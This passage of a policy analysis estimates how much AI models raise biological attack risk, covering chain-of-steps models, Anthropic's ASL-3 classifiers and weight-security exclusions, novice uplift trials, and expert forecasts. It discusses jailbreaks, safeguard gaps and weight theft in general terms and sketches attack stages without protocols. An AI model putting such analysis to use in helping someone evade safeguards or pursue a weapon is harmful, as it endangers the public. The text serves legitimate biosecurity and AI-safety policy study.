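AI may ease a step without removing it. For a lone actor who normally has a 10% chance of passing each step, help that raises the chance to about 32% at two steps has the same effect as removing one step, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.1. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) relies on this idea. It judges that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could ease four of the seven steps in a standard chain, and concludes that this effectively shortens the chain. It therefore rejects the view that a tool matters only if it can get an attacker through the whole chain on its own. However, the judgement about the four steps is subjective, and four eased steps could equal two removed steps or a small fraction of one, depending on how much each is eased.

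Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, estimated how much easier a chatbot makes a biological attack. Walsh used data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Half had the internet and a chatbot, and half had only the internet. Walsh treated the experts' accuracy scores for these answers as chances of success, multiplied them across the five steps, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected deaths were 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

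Those figures correspond to overall chances of 0.5% and 1.7%, or to passing a typical step about 35% and 44% of the time. A modest gain at every step more than tripled the overall chance. But the experiment measured written plans, and Walsh acknowledges that carrying out a plan is different. OpenAI had also found no statistically significant difference between the two groups at the planning stage, so some of the tripling may be noise. The chatbot in the experiment was much weaker than current models.

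Safeguards lengthen the chain again for people who depend on the AI model. Suppose AI has cut the invented chain to two steps, and safeguards restore two steps for everyone except states, which have their own specialists and computers. Expected successes fall from 100 to 1 for lone actors and from 25 to 6.25 for groups, and stay at 4.05 for states. The total falls 91%, from about 129 to 11.3, while the state share rises from 3% to 36%.

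The exemption for states accounts for little of that rise. If the safeguards added two steps for states as well, states' expected successes would fall to 3.3, and their share would still be 31%. Each restored step multiplies an actor's chance of success by the chance of passing that step, so it removes 90% of lone actors' successes, 50% of groups' and 10% of states'. A safeguard that adds the same step for everyone therefore shifts the remaining risk toward powerful actors.

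Even so, groups are the largest remaining source in this example, with 55% of the total. The first restored step prevents about 102 expected successes. The second prevents only about 15, because the first has already stopped most of the lone actors. A third step would mainly affect groups.

### If states rarely try

The example's least realistic assumption is that every actor is equally willing to attack, since states that had biological weapons have mostly not used them. If a state were only a hundredth as likely to make an attempt as a lone actor or a group, its expected successes in the example would fall from 4.05 to about 0.04.

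The safeguards still cut the total from about 125 to 7.3, or by 94%. The state share still rises by a factor of about 17, but only from 0.03% to 0.6%. Groups now account for 86% of the remaining total. Even with all seven steps in place, groups would account for a much larger share than states, which would overtake them only in a chain of 13 steps or more.

The model supports the claim that safeguards shift the threat toward better-resourced actors, but it supports the claim about states only if states are nearly as likely to attack as other actors. The finding about groups depends on their intent too. If groups were also a hundredth as likely to try, lone actors would account for about 91% of the risk remaining after safeguards. Most terrorist groups have shown little interest in biological weapons.

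The Effective Altruism Forum post *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* attributes most of the risk to bioterrorism. It argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that technical limits have held them back. It therefore favours measures that make weapons harder for poorly resourced attackers to obtain, including AI safeguards. Nelson has since stressed a different danger, warning in an article with Rebecca Hersman that the focus on individuals “leaves state-based and terrorist group threats dangerously under-examined” (quoted by almauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). The two positions are compatible, because a threat can be smaller than another and still receive too little study, especially if safeguards have already reduced the larger one.

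### Skill, persistence and severity

The three-class example treats all lone actors as equally able, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 lone actors have some training and pass each step 55% of the time, while the other 9,000 pass it 5% of the time, so the average is still 10%. With two steps, lone actors would now be expected to succeed 325 times instead of 100. Restoring two steps would reduce this to about 92, instead of 1. The total falls by 71%, and the state share ends at 4% instead of 36%.

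If the trained people don't need the AI model, the safeguards add no steps for them, and the total falls by only 12%. The estimated benefit of a safeguard therefore depends heavily on how many lone actors are experts. When skill varies, the steps are also not independent, because anyone who passes the first is probably skilled and likely to pass the next. Sandberg and Nelson's continuous scale of power allows for these differences in skill, which sorting people into a few classes would hide.

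In the model, each actor also gets only one attempt at each step. If every actor could attempt each step five times, a lone actor would pass a given step 41% of the time. Restoring two steps would then cut lone actors' expected successes by 83% instead of 99%. But repeated attempts can all fail, as Aum's did with bacteria, and each one costs money and gives the police another chance to notice.

That risk of discovery is a form of deterrence, which the model leaves out. An extra step can deter people from starting, either because success looks unlikely or because they would have to risk discovery by a supplier or colleague. A safeguard that deters people in this way prevents more attacks than multiplying the chances of passing each step would suggest. For a state, the relevant fear is retaliation, and restoring a step that its scientists can easily pass would do little to increase that fear.

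The number of people willing to attack may also change. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, the blogger jefftk expects a wider range of people to try to cause harm as doing so requires less knowledge, talent, motivation and resources. An AI model that guided someone through the whole process could attract people who would never have spent years learning virology. In the formulas, C would rise as N fell, so the risk from weak actors would grow faster than it does in the table. Safeguards that kept the process difficult would limit both changes.

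The model counts successes without weighting them by the harm they cause. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites estimates that a chemical or biological attack ten times as deadly as another is about a third as likely. On that pattern, attacks at each tenfold higher death toll contribute about three times as much expected harm as those at the level below, so the rarest and deadliest attacks account for most of the expected harm. If only powerful actors can carry out those attacks, a count of successes understates the danger from powerful actors. In the example, if state attacks were a hundred times as deadly as the others, this would exactly offset states' hundredfold lower intent, and their share of expected harm after safeguards would return to 36%. However, the pattern comes from mostly small attacks, and the 2017 paper calls its extrapolation to billions of deaths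 naive.

Severity and the chance of success also affect each other. Walsh gives the example of someone who wants to contaminate a salad bar before a local election. A more dangerous strain of salmonella would make people sicker, but it would be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success. It might also provoke a faster public health response, which would reduce the harm. An analyst therefore can't change one quantity and assume the other stays fixed.

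### If one step is much harder than the rest

When the steps differ in difficulty, the chance of completing the chain is the product of each step's chance, s₁ × s₂ × … × s_N. An actor who passes two steps with probability 0.9 and a third with probability 0.01 has an overall chance of 0.81%. Making the two easy steps certain raises this only to 1%, but increasing the probability of passing the hard step to 0.1 raises it to 8.1%. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the most difficult step is the main limit on what actors can do, and they recommend keeping the necessary steps hard to complete and hard to bypass.

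This result matters for AI because language models may not help with the hardest step. In the six-stage chain of *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, AI helps mainly by providing information in the first stage and part of the third. The main barriers in the second, fourth and fifth stages are physical or depend on tacit knowledge. If those barriers remain high, a chatbot adds less danger than the two-step example suggests, and blocking the chatbot removes little of it. If AI also helps people troubleshoot laboratory work, safeguards restrict help with a much more important step.

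Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the difficulty of testing how an organism spreads rules out weak actors as makers of newly designed organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. To be confident that such an organism would spread in the real world, its makers would have to test its spread and repeat the test after every design change. Montague puts this step at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones. In Montague's view, better AI would not remove the difficulty, because the test requires data about the environment that no amount of computing can supply.

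Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could produce such an organism. Because they could easily get round access controls such as DNA order screening, Montague argues that governments should rely more on intelligence services to detect the large programme that testing would require. Montague thinks the most likely culprits are ideologically driven organisations like Aum, because states have easier ways to make war. The model gives a similar result when states have low intent.

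Sandberg and Nelson found that the culprit would probably be powerful unless the chain of steps was short, and an extremely hard step strengthens that result. Montague presents the argument as a correction of their work, but misreports them as finding that weak actors as a class make up most of the danger. The actual disagreement is over whether technology can shorten the chain enough to make weak actors the likelier culprits. Montague's answer depends on assigning enormous difficulty to one step, an estimate based on reasoning about ecosystems rather than measurements.

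The argument also leaves out existing diseases, whose ability to spread is already known. Montague considers them less dangerous than new ones, since doctors would recognise them and might have vaccines and treatments ready. But an existing disease can still kill millions, and Righetti's estimates for lone actors concern viruses about as complex as influenza. Making the earlier steps harder for weak actors could still prevent a great deal of harm from such diseases.

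## The 2025 safeguards against novices, and trials of how much help they withhold

The restored steps in that model stand for real measures, and some of the best documented date from May 2025. That month Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used before, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It did so because Opus 4 performed clearly better than the previous model on tests related to weapons, and the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone trying to make one. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the protections.

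### What the classifiers block

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires ASL-3 safeguards once a model could significantly help people with “basic technical backgrounds”, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. Anthropic was concerned that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. These people correspond to the many weak actors in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

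Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main new barrier, a set of classifiers that are themselves language models and work in real time. Anthropic listed forbidden uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses in between that touch on the same subjects but may be legitimate. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

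The classifiers are meant mainly to stop sustained guidance rather than to block every dangerous fact, because Anthropic expects a novice's weapons project to take months and involve dozens of questions. Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, gives the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example of what users might still obtain. The company worries most about "universal jailbreaks", ways of writing requests that reliably defeat the safeguards across a whole subject. Expert testers still find gaps, but Anthropic says finding them takes significant effort, which favours skilled and patient attackers over novices.

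The assumption that novices need months of help could be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and then carry it out alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that the company would then have less confidence in its safeguards, though the classifiers could still block that single conversation. In 2025 Anthropic planned to search past conversations for people who had got past the safeguards, using slower but better classifiers. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

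### Whom the security standard left out

Classifiers offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and runs it on other computers. ASL-3 therefore includes a security standard, which among other measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

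Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can develop new methods of attack. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4, it also excluded all “sophisticated insiders”, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Until then, the only insiders it had expressly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

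Anthropic's policy excludes these attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The exclusion therefore rests on a judgement that Opus 4 would be of little use to a state weapons programme, rather than on a claim that no company can keep out a determined government.

This exclusion applies only to theft. A government scientist who uses Claude through the ordinary service faces the same classifiers as a student. If Anthropic was right that states would gain little, stealing Opus 4 would make a state hardly more dangerous in biology. If it was wrong, the most capable attackers could get unrestricted help that novices could not, and the threat from states would grow in absolute terms, though the classifiers would not be the cause.

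### How the companies set their thresholds

The levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also begin with attackers of limited ability or means. The table paraphrases the levels that apply to biology.

| Level | Who would get the help | What the help would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
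| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | New weapon designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or a model that does the work itself with connected equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or a complete production cycle without human help |
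| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Only Anthropic's CBRN-4 mentions states. Anthropic expected that level to require further protections, called ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. OpenAI's Critical level covers experts, which would include both a state's scientists and a lone virologist. Google DeepMind's level depends on an attacker's resources rather than training, so it could include the lone virologist and a modestly funded group but would exclude a large state programme.

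An expert who uses AI to make a known agent falls between OpenAI's two levels, because High concerns novices and the part of Critical that mentions experts concerns new threats. OpenAI may assume that experts need little help with known agents, but some trained people might need help outside their own speciality, and the number of trained people among lone actors made a large difference to the results in the previous section.

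The levels also measure different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the companies' rules for cyberattacks and points out that Google DeepMind's level depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what a model can do. The same model could therefore reach one company's level but not the other's. The biology levels differ in the same way. The paper tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biology as well, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

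### Known weapons and novel weapons

By February 2026 Anthropic was treating known and novel weapons as separate threats from different attackers. Its risk report describes individuals or small groups with limited resources who might use AI to obtain a known weapon. It also describes better-resourced teams with expert support who might develop a novel weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic says its main concern with novel weapons is secret weapons programmes, and it cites the State Department's 2025 report on arms control compliance as credible evidence that some exist.

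Anthropic also lists more protections against known weapons: classifiers, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, checks on users who need an exemption, and security for the model weights. For novel weapons, it lists only continued testing of what its models can do, and says it may add classifiers later.

Anthropic thought testing was enough because it judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet substantially help a well-resourced team with a new weapon. But it had not worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to such a team, so it did not know exactly what to test for. On one test of creative biological engineering with harmless agents, which Anthropic considers a weak signal, Opus 4.6 scored about 60%, compared with 14% for people with doctorates.

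The company rated its contribution to the risk from known weapons “very low but not negligible”. It rated the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. Taken at face value, the ratings mean that well-resourced teams account for more of the remaining risk than novices do, as the claim about a shift would predict. However, the first rating depends on the safeguards working, and the second on the model not being capable enough to need them. The ratings are also no evidence that stopping novices increased the threat from well-resourced teams.

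### Trials of written plans and answers

How much risk ASL-3 removed depends on how much help novices would otherwise have received. Early studies suggested that they would have received very little. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published an exercise in which small teams planned biological attacks, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. That same month, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology said that language models gave no information beyond what was on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which quotes the commission, came to much the same conclusion about the models publicly available in late 2024. Companies have since replaced all of those models with much stronger ones.

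Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 found a larger effect. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, give or take 13 points. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, slightly below Anthropic's warning threshold of 2.8 times. Every participant with Opus 4 still made at least one critical error. The average was 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released without ASL-3 safeguards.

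Anthropic did not repeat this trial with Opus 4.6. It gives ASL-3 protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and saves the expensive trials for weaker models that may not need those protections. That is a sensible way to decide which models to protect, but it means Anthropic has tested its strongest models with fewer novices than some of its weaker ones.

The company Scale AI and the research group SecureBio ran a broader trial, also with models from 2025, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Ten had no scientific background and answered many questions each, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with or without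 AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, much less than the novices had.

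AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices with AI scored 53% and those with only the internet scored 58%. The organisers had given every participant the scientific paper that described the method, so even those without AI had the most useful source from the start. A good part of AI's benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from helping novices find the right information, which matters less to an expert who already knows where to look.

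In most of the other tests, the best AI model scored higher on its own than novices did with AI. People often failed to get the most out of the models, or did not trust a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that those safeguards barely hindered misuse. This is a fair criticism of ordinary refusal training in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about ASL-3, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under those protections. The problems also tested knowledge that legitimate biologists use, much of which the ASL-3 classifiers are supposed to let through.

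The most recent of these trials tested Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection AI released in November 2026. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for rebuilding a historical pandemic virus (Reflection AI, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

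The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly. But nobody can score below zero, so the typical participant, who scored zero with AI, can't have gained anything that the grading would detect. The person who scored 56 may have gained something. One success among ten people is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If even 1% of novices could produce a good plan with AI, the average novice would still look harmless, but a large population would contain many people who could produce one.

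The difference between Beam and Kimi K3 may also reflect their safeguards more than their knowledge. They scored almost the same on tests of virology and human pathogens, but in a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical laboratory work found much less benefit than Anthropic or Scale AI had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Righetti, whose estimates of the risk from lone actors appear earlier, was a senior author. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund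 the trial but had no authority over its design.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants could spend up to 156 hours on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

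The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The organisers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

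Other measures suggest that AI did help somewhat. Of the people with AI, 68.8% managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

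Even the top of that range falls short of Righetti's scenario for a 1% annual chance of an epidemic, in which AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.35 gives about 15.5%, a gain of nine percentage points on tasks easier than synthesising a virus.

The trial probably overstates how many novices could succeed, with or without AI, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to buy anything, hide anything or connect the stages into one project. A real novice would have to do all of that. The trial may also understate the danger in other ways, because participants could work only during their sessions and anyone who was getting close ran out of time in August, while a determined attacker could continue for years. Half of the participants studied biology or a related subject, but they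 had no strong personal reason to finish beyond their pay and a bonus.

No restriction on an AI model would have stopped the five people who succeeded with only the internet. They did not make anything dangerous, but their success shows that some people with almost no laboratory experience can learn these techniques from websites and videos if someone else provides the laboratory.

### Why the written and physical results differ

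A novice can copy a good answer in a written test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Hong and colleagues add that experts write most biology tests for AI, and use technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued, may not recognise a bad answer.

The internet alone also helped novices much more in the laboratory than on written problems. Novices without AI got only about 5% of the written problems right, but more than half learned to grow cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became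 more convinced that it would have helped them.

Some of the difference may come from the participants. The largest gain in Scale AI's study was on a DNA design task, where novices scored 78% with AI and 17% without it, but these novices could program and had technical backgrounds. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so using it more would not necessarily have helped.

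These results bear on the earlier dispute over tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments assume. To support this, they also asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

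The laboratory trial supports part of their argument. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, because a mentor traditionally teaches scientists sterile technique and what healthy cells look like. Most novices managed it anyway, with or without AI. Videos and practice were enough to teach them whatever tacit knowledge the task required.

Brent and McKelvey got accurate guidance in conversations they held themselves, and they could judge the answers. A novice might not be able to get the same guidance or use it. In the laboratory, 73 of the 77 people with AI did not complete the core tasks, although their models were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested. Some failed because they lacked correct information, so this result does not prove that a lack of tacit knowledge stopped them.

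### Whether newer models would help more

The DNA assembly task is the clearest case of participants failing because they lacked information. They had to choose the right pieces of DNA and materials from a long list, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

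A better model could fix this kind of mistake without improving anyone's hands-on laboratory skills. By late 2026 even open-weight models were good at related work on a computer. On a ten-problem test of DNA design, Reflection AI found that three of them succeeded in every attempt that counted, and that 11 of the 13 it tried solved each problem at least once. If models like these had been available in the laboratory trial, more people might have got past the assembly task.

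It is hard to guess how many more would have finished, because they would still have had to produce the virus, which participants also found difficult. The Beam trial also shows that strong test results do not guarantee useful help for untrained people. Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on a test about human pathogens, yet nine of its ten users scored zero. But those users had only five hours, and the model sometimes refused to help them.

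Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. People are getting better at using AI, and developers are connecting models to specialised biology software and automated laboratory equipment, which could do some of the steps the novices failed at. Reflection AI has started laboratory trials for more capable models. Companies have restricted biology more widely on their 2026 models, which suggests that the 2025 laboratory result does not reassure them about current models.

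### How much a safeguard could remove

If novices would mostly fail even with AI, blocking them changes the threat very little. Suppose AI makes a novice R times as likely to succeed. A perfect safeguard returns the chance of success to what it was without AI, so it removes a fraction 1 − 1/R of the novice risk, which is zero when R is 1.

The next table applies this to the invented example from the first section, in which novices cause 0.4 percentage points of a 1% annual risk and states cause 0.2. It assumes that every novice attacker uses AI and that the safeguard does not change how many people try.

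| Estimate of R | Novice risk removed | Total annual risk afterwards | State share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI gives no help | 0% | 1.00% | 20% |
| 1.32, central estimate from the laboratory trial | 24% | 0.90% | 22% |
| 2.35, top of the range from that estimate | 57% | 0.77% | 26% |
| 3.5, Scale AI's written and computer tasks | 71% | 0.71% | 28% |

On the central laboratory estimate, the state share rises by only two percentage points, which is too small a shift to justify changing defences. The share in the last row is close to the three quarters assumed in the original example, but it rests on the assumption that a better score on biology problems means an equally large increase in the chance of carrying out an attack. The laboratory trial gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

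Safeguards could still have a larger effect than the table suggests if they also deter people from trying. Access to AI helped novices start tasks and get further before they failed, and someone who makes early progress may be more likely to persist. None of the trials could measure deterrence, because the organisers had recruited the participants and told them what to attempt.

As models become more useful to novices, the safeguard becomes more valuable and shifts a larger share of the threat toward states and well-resourced organisations. Anthropic had to choose its protections for Opus 4 before the laboratory trial began. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, nine months after Opus 4's release, the company was already selling Opus 4.6. Developers who wait for evidence of this quality will usually be deciding on protections for a newer model than the one in the trial.

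## A 2025 expert forecast of how far safeguards lower the risk of an epidemic

Trials can measure how well novices do at particular tasks, but not how often someone would go on to start an epidemic, so researchers have had to rely on people's best guesses. In a large survey published in 2025, experts expected advances in AI to make a human-caused epidemic four or five times as likely, and a package of safeguards to undo most of the increase. But the package went well beyond what an AI company can do to its own models, and the survey's totals do not show who would pose the remaining risk.

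### The survey and its conditions

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

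The researchers then asked for the same estimate under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Some of the other assumptions raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

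The questions about safeguards assumed instead that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% without further safeguards and 0.4% with them. The study's abstract gives 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% in succession, but the 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%, not from 1.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the package as requiring developers of the most capable models to keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

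Of these measures, only the protection against jailbreaks resembles what Anthropic did in 2025. DNA screening could also stop an attacker who had never used AI. Keeping weights private would require every leading developer to comply, and companies such as Moonshot and Reflection AI still publish theirs. The 0.4% forecast is for all the measures combined, so the full drop of 0.85 percentage points can't be credited to classifiers and refusal training.

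### What the totals say about a shift

The institute's summary does not divide the risk among lone actors, groups, states and accidents, so any estimate of how each one's share changes depends on assumptions. Suppose that states and accidents together contribute 0.1 percentage points, and that neither AI nor the safeguards change this amount.

| Situation | Total annual risk | Share from states and accidents |
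|---|---|---|
| No further AI progress | 0.3% | 33% |
| AI helps 50% of non-experts | 1.25% | 8% |
| The same AI, with the package | 0.4% | 25% |

The safeguards triple the share of the risk that comes from states and accidents, but that share is still lower than it was before the AI progress. On these assumptions, AI shifts the threat toward weak actors, and the safeguards reverse most of that shift.

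The same totals would also fit a much more worrying split, in which AI doubles the risk from states and accidents to 0.2 points, the package does nothing to reduce it, and those sources make up half of the remaining risk. DNA screening also complicates the comparison, because it could reduce the original 0.3% as well as the risk that AI added. The medians may come from different people, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough idea of what any single expert believed.

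A later survey by the institute provides a better clue. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about Active Site's laboratory trial and the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. The outbreak had to be caused by humans, accidentally or deliberately, and kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. They also asked how the risk would change if repeating the trial with newer models gave different results. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of those with AI did, and 1.3% if 50% did.

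These answers lie almost on a straight line, with each extra five percentage points of novice success adding about 0.1 percentage points of risk. Extended to zero novice success, the line gives a risk of about 0.2%, which would come from experts, organised groups, states and accidents. That 0.2% is two thirds of the total risk when 5% of novices succeed, but only 29% when 25% do. If a safeguard held novice success at 5%, most of the remaining risk would therefore come from sources other than novices.

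This calculation assumes that AI able to help novices would help no one else. Some forecasters probably expected it to help experts too, in which case novices account for less of the increase. The calculation also cannot show how much of the 0.2% comes from states.

Forecasters have considered some of these sources separately, but not in a way that fills the gap. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked separately about laboratory escapes, the use of biological weapons and state programmes. Both superforecasters and biorisk experts expected several countries to be suspected of having weapons programmes by 2050. They also expected, on average, fewer than one laboratory escape with at least 1,000 deaths by then. But a forecast of how many countries have programmes does not show how many will use biological weapons,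 and the questions did not concern AI safeguards. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* again combines accidents with releases by states and non-state actors in a single total.

### GovAI's model of lone actors

In the GovAI report, Righetti, who co-wrote the 2025 survey study, instead built up an estimate of the risk from one kind of attacker. The model covers attacks in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a contagious virus that kills more than 10,000 people. It would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many people working on its weapons, and the anthrax letters.

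Righetti focused on lone actors without expertise because experts and moderately resourced groups can plausibly already make a dangerous virus, so AI would change their chances less. The report leaves anthrax attacks and state misuse to separate analysis. It describes its estimates as closer to a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI than to the total.

The model starts from three barriers. An attacker has to identify a virus that would cause an epidemic, make it in a laboratory, and obtain the materials and carry out the plan without being stopped. Righetti rates the first two as hard and the third as medium. The annual expected deaths are then the product of six quantities:

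- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the fraction who could make the virus in a working laboratory
- the fraction of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
- the chance that such a person would try in a given year
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic
- the average number of deaths in such an epidemic

Only some of these have good data behind them. University records show roughly how many people have the relevant degrees, and natural pandemics give a guide to the death toll. For the practical obstacles, Righetti had to use remote comparisons such as plots against American presidents, about 6% of which at least injured their target, and elaborate heists, 78% of which succeeded. The final estimates were about 67% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 26% for everyone else.

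Intent was even harder to estimate. Past terrorist cases suggested about one attempt a year for every hundred million science graduates, while assassination attempts on presidents suggested a rate ten times as high. Some of the surveyed experts gave far higher estimates, and Righetti suspected they had misunderstood the question.

The model also accounts for people giving up. Righetti assumes that only about 8% of those who work on a virus for a month would still be working on it after a year. According to the survey, most successes among people with science degrees would come from those who persisted for at least a year. AI would therefore add the most risk if it let people succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up. A safeguard could likewise prevent attacks just by slowing people down.

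In the scenario where AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, the number of people able to make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the chance of an epidemic would rise only to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year.

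### A shift toward trained individuals

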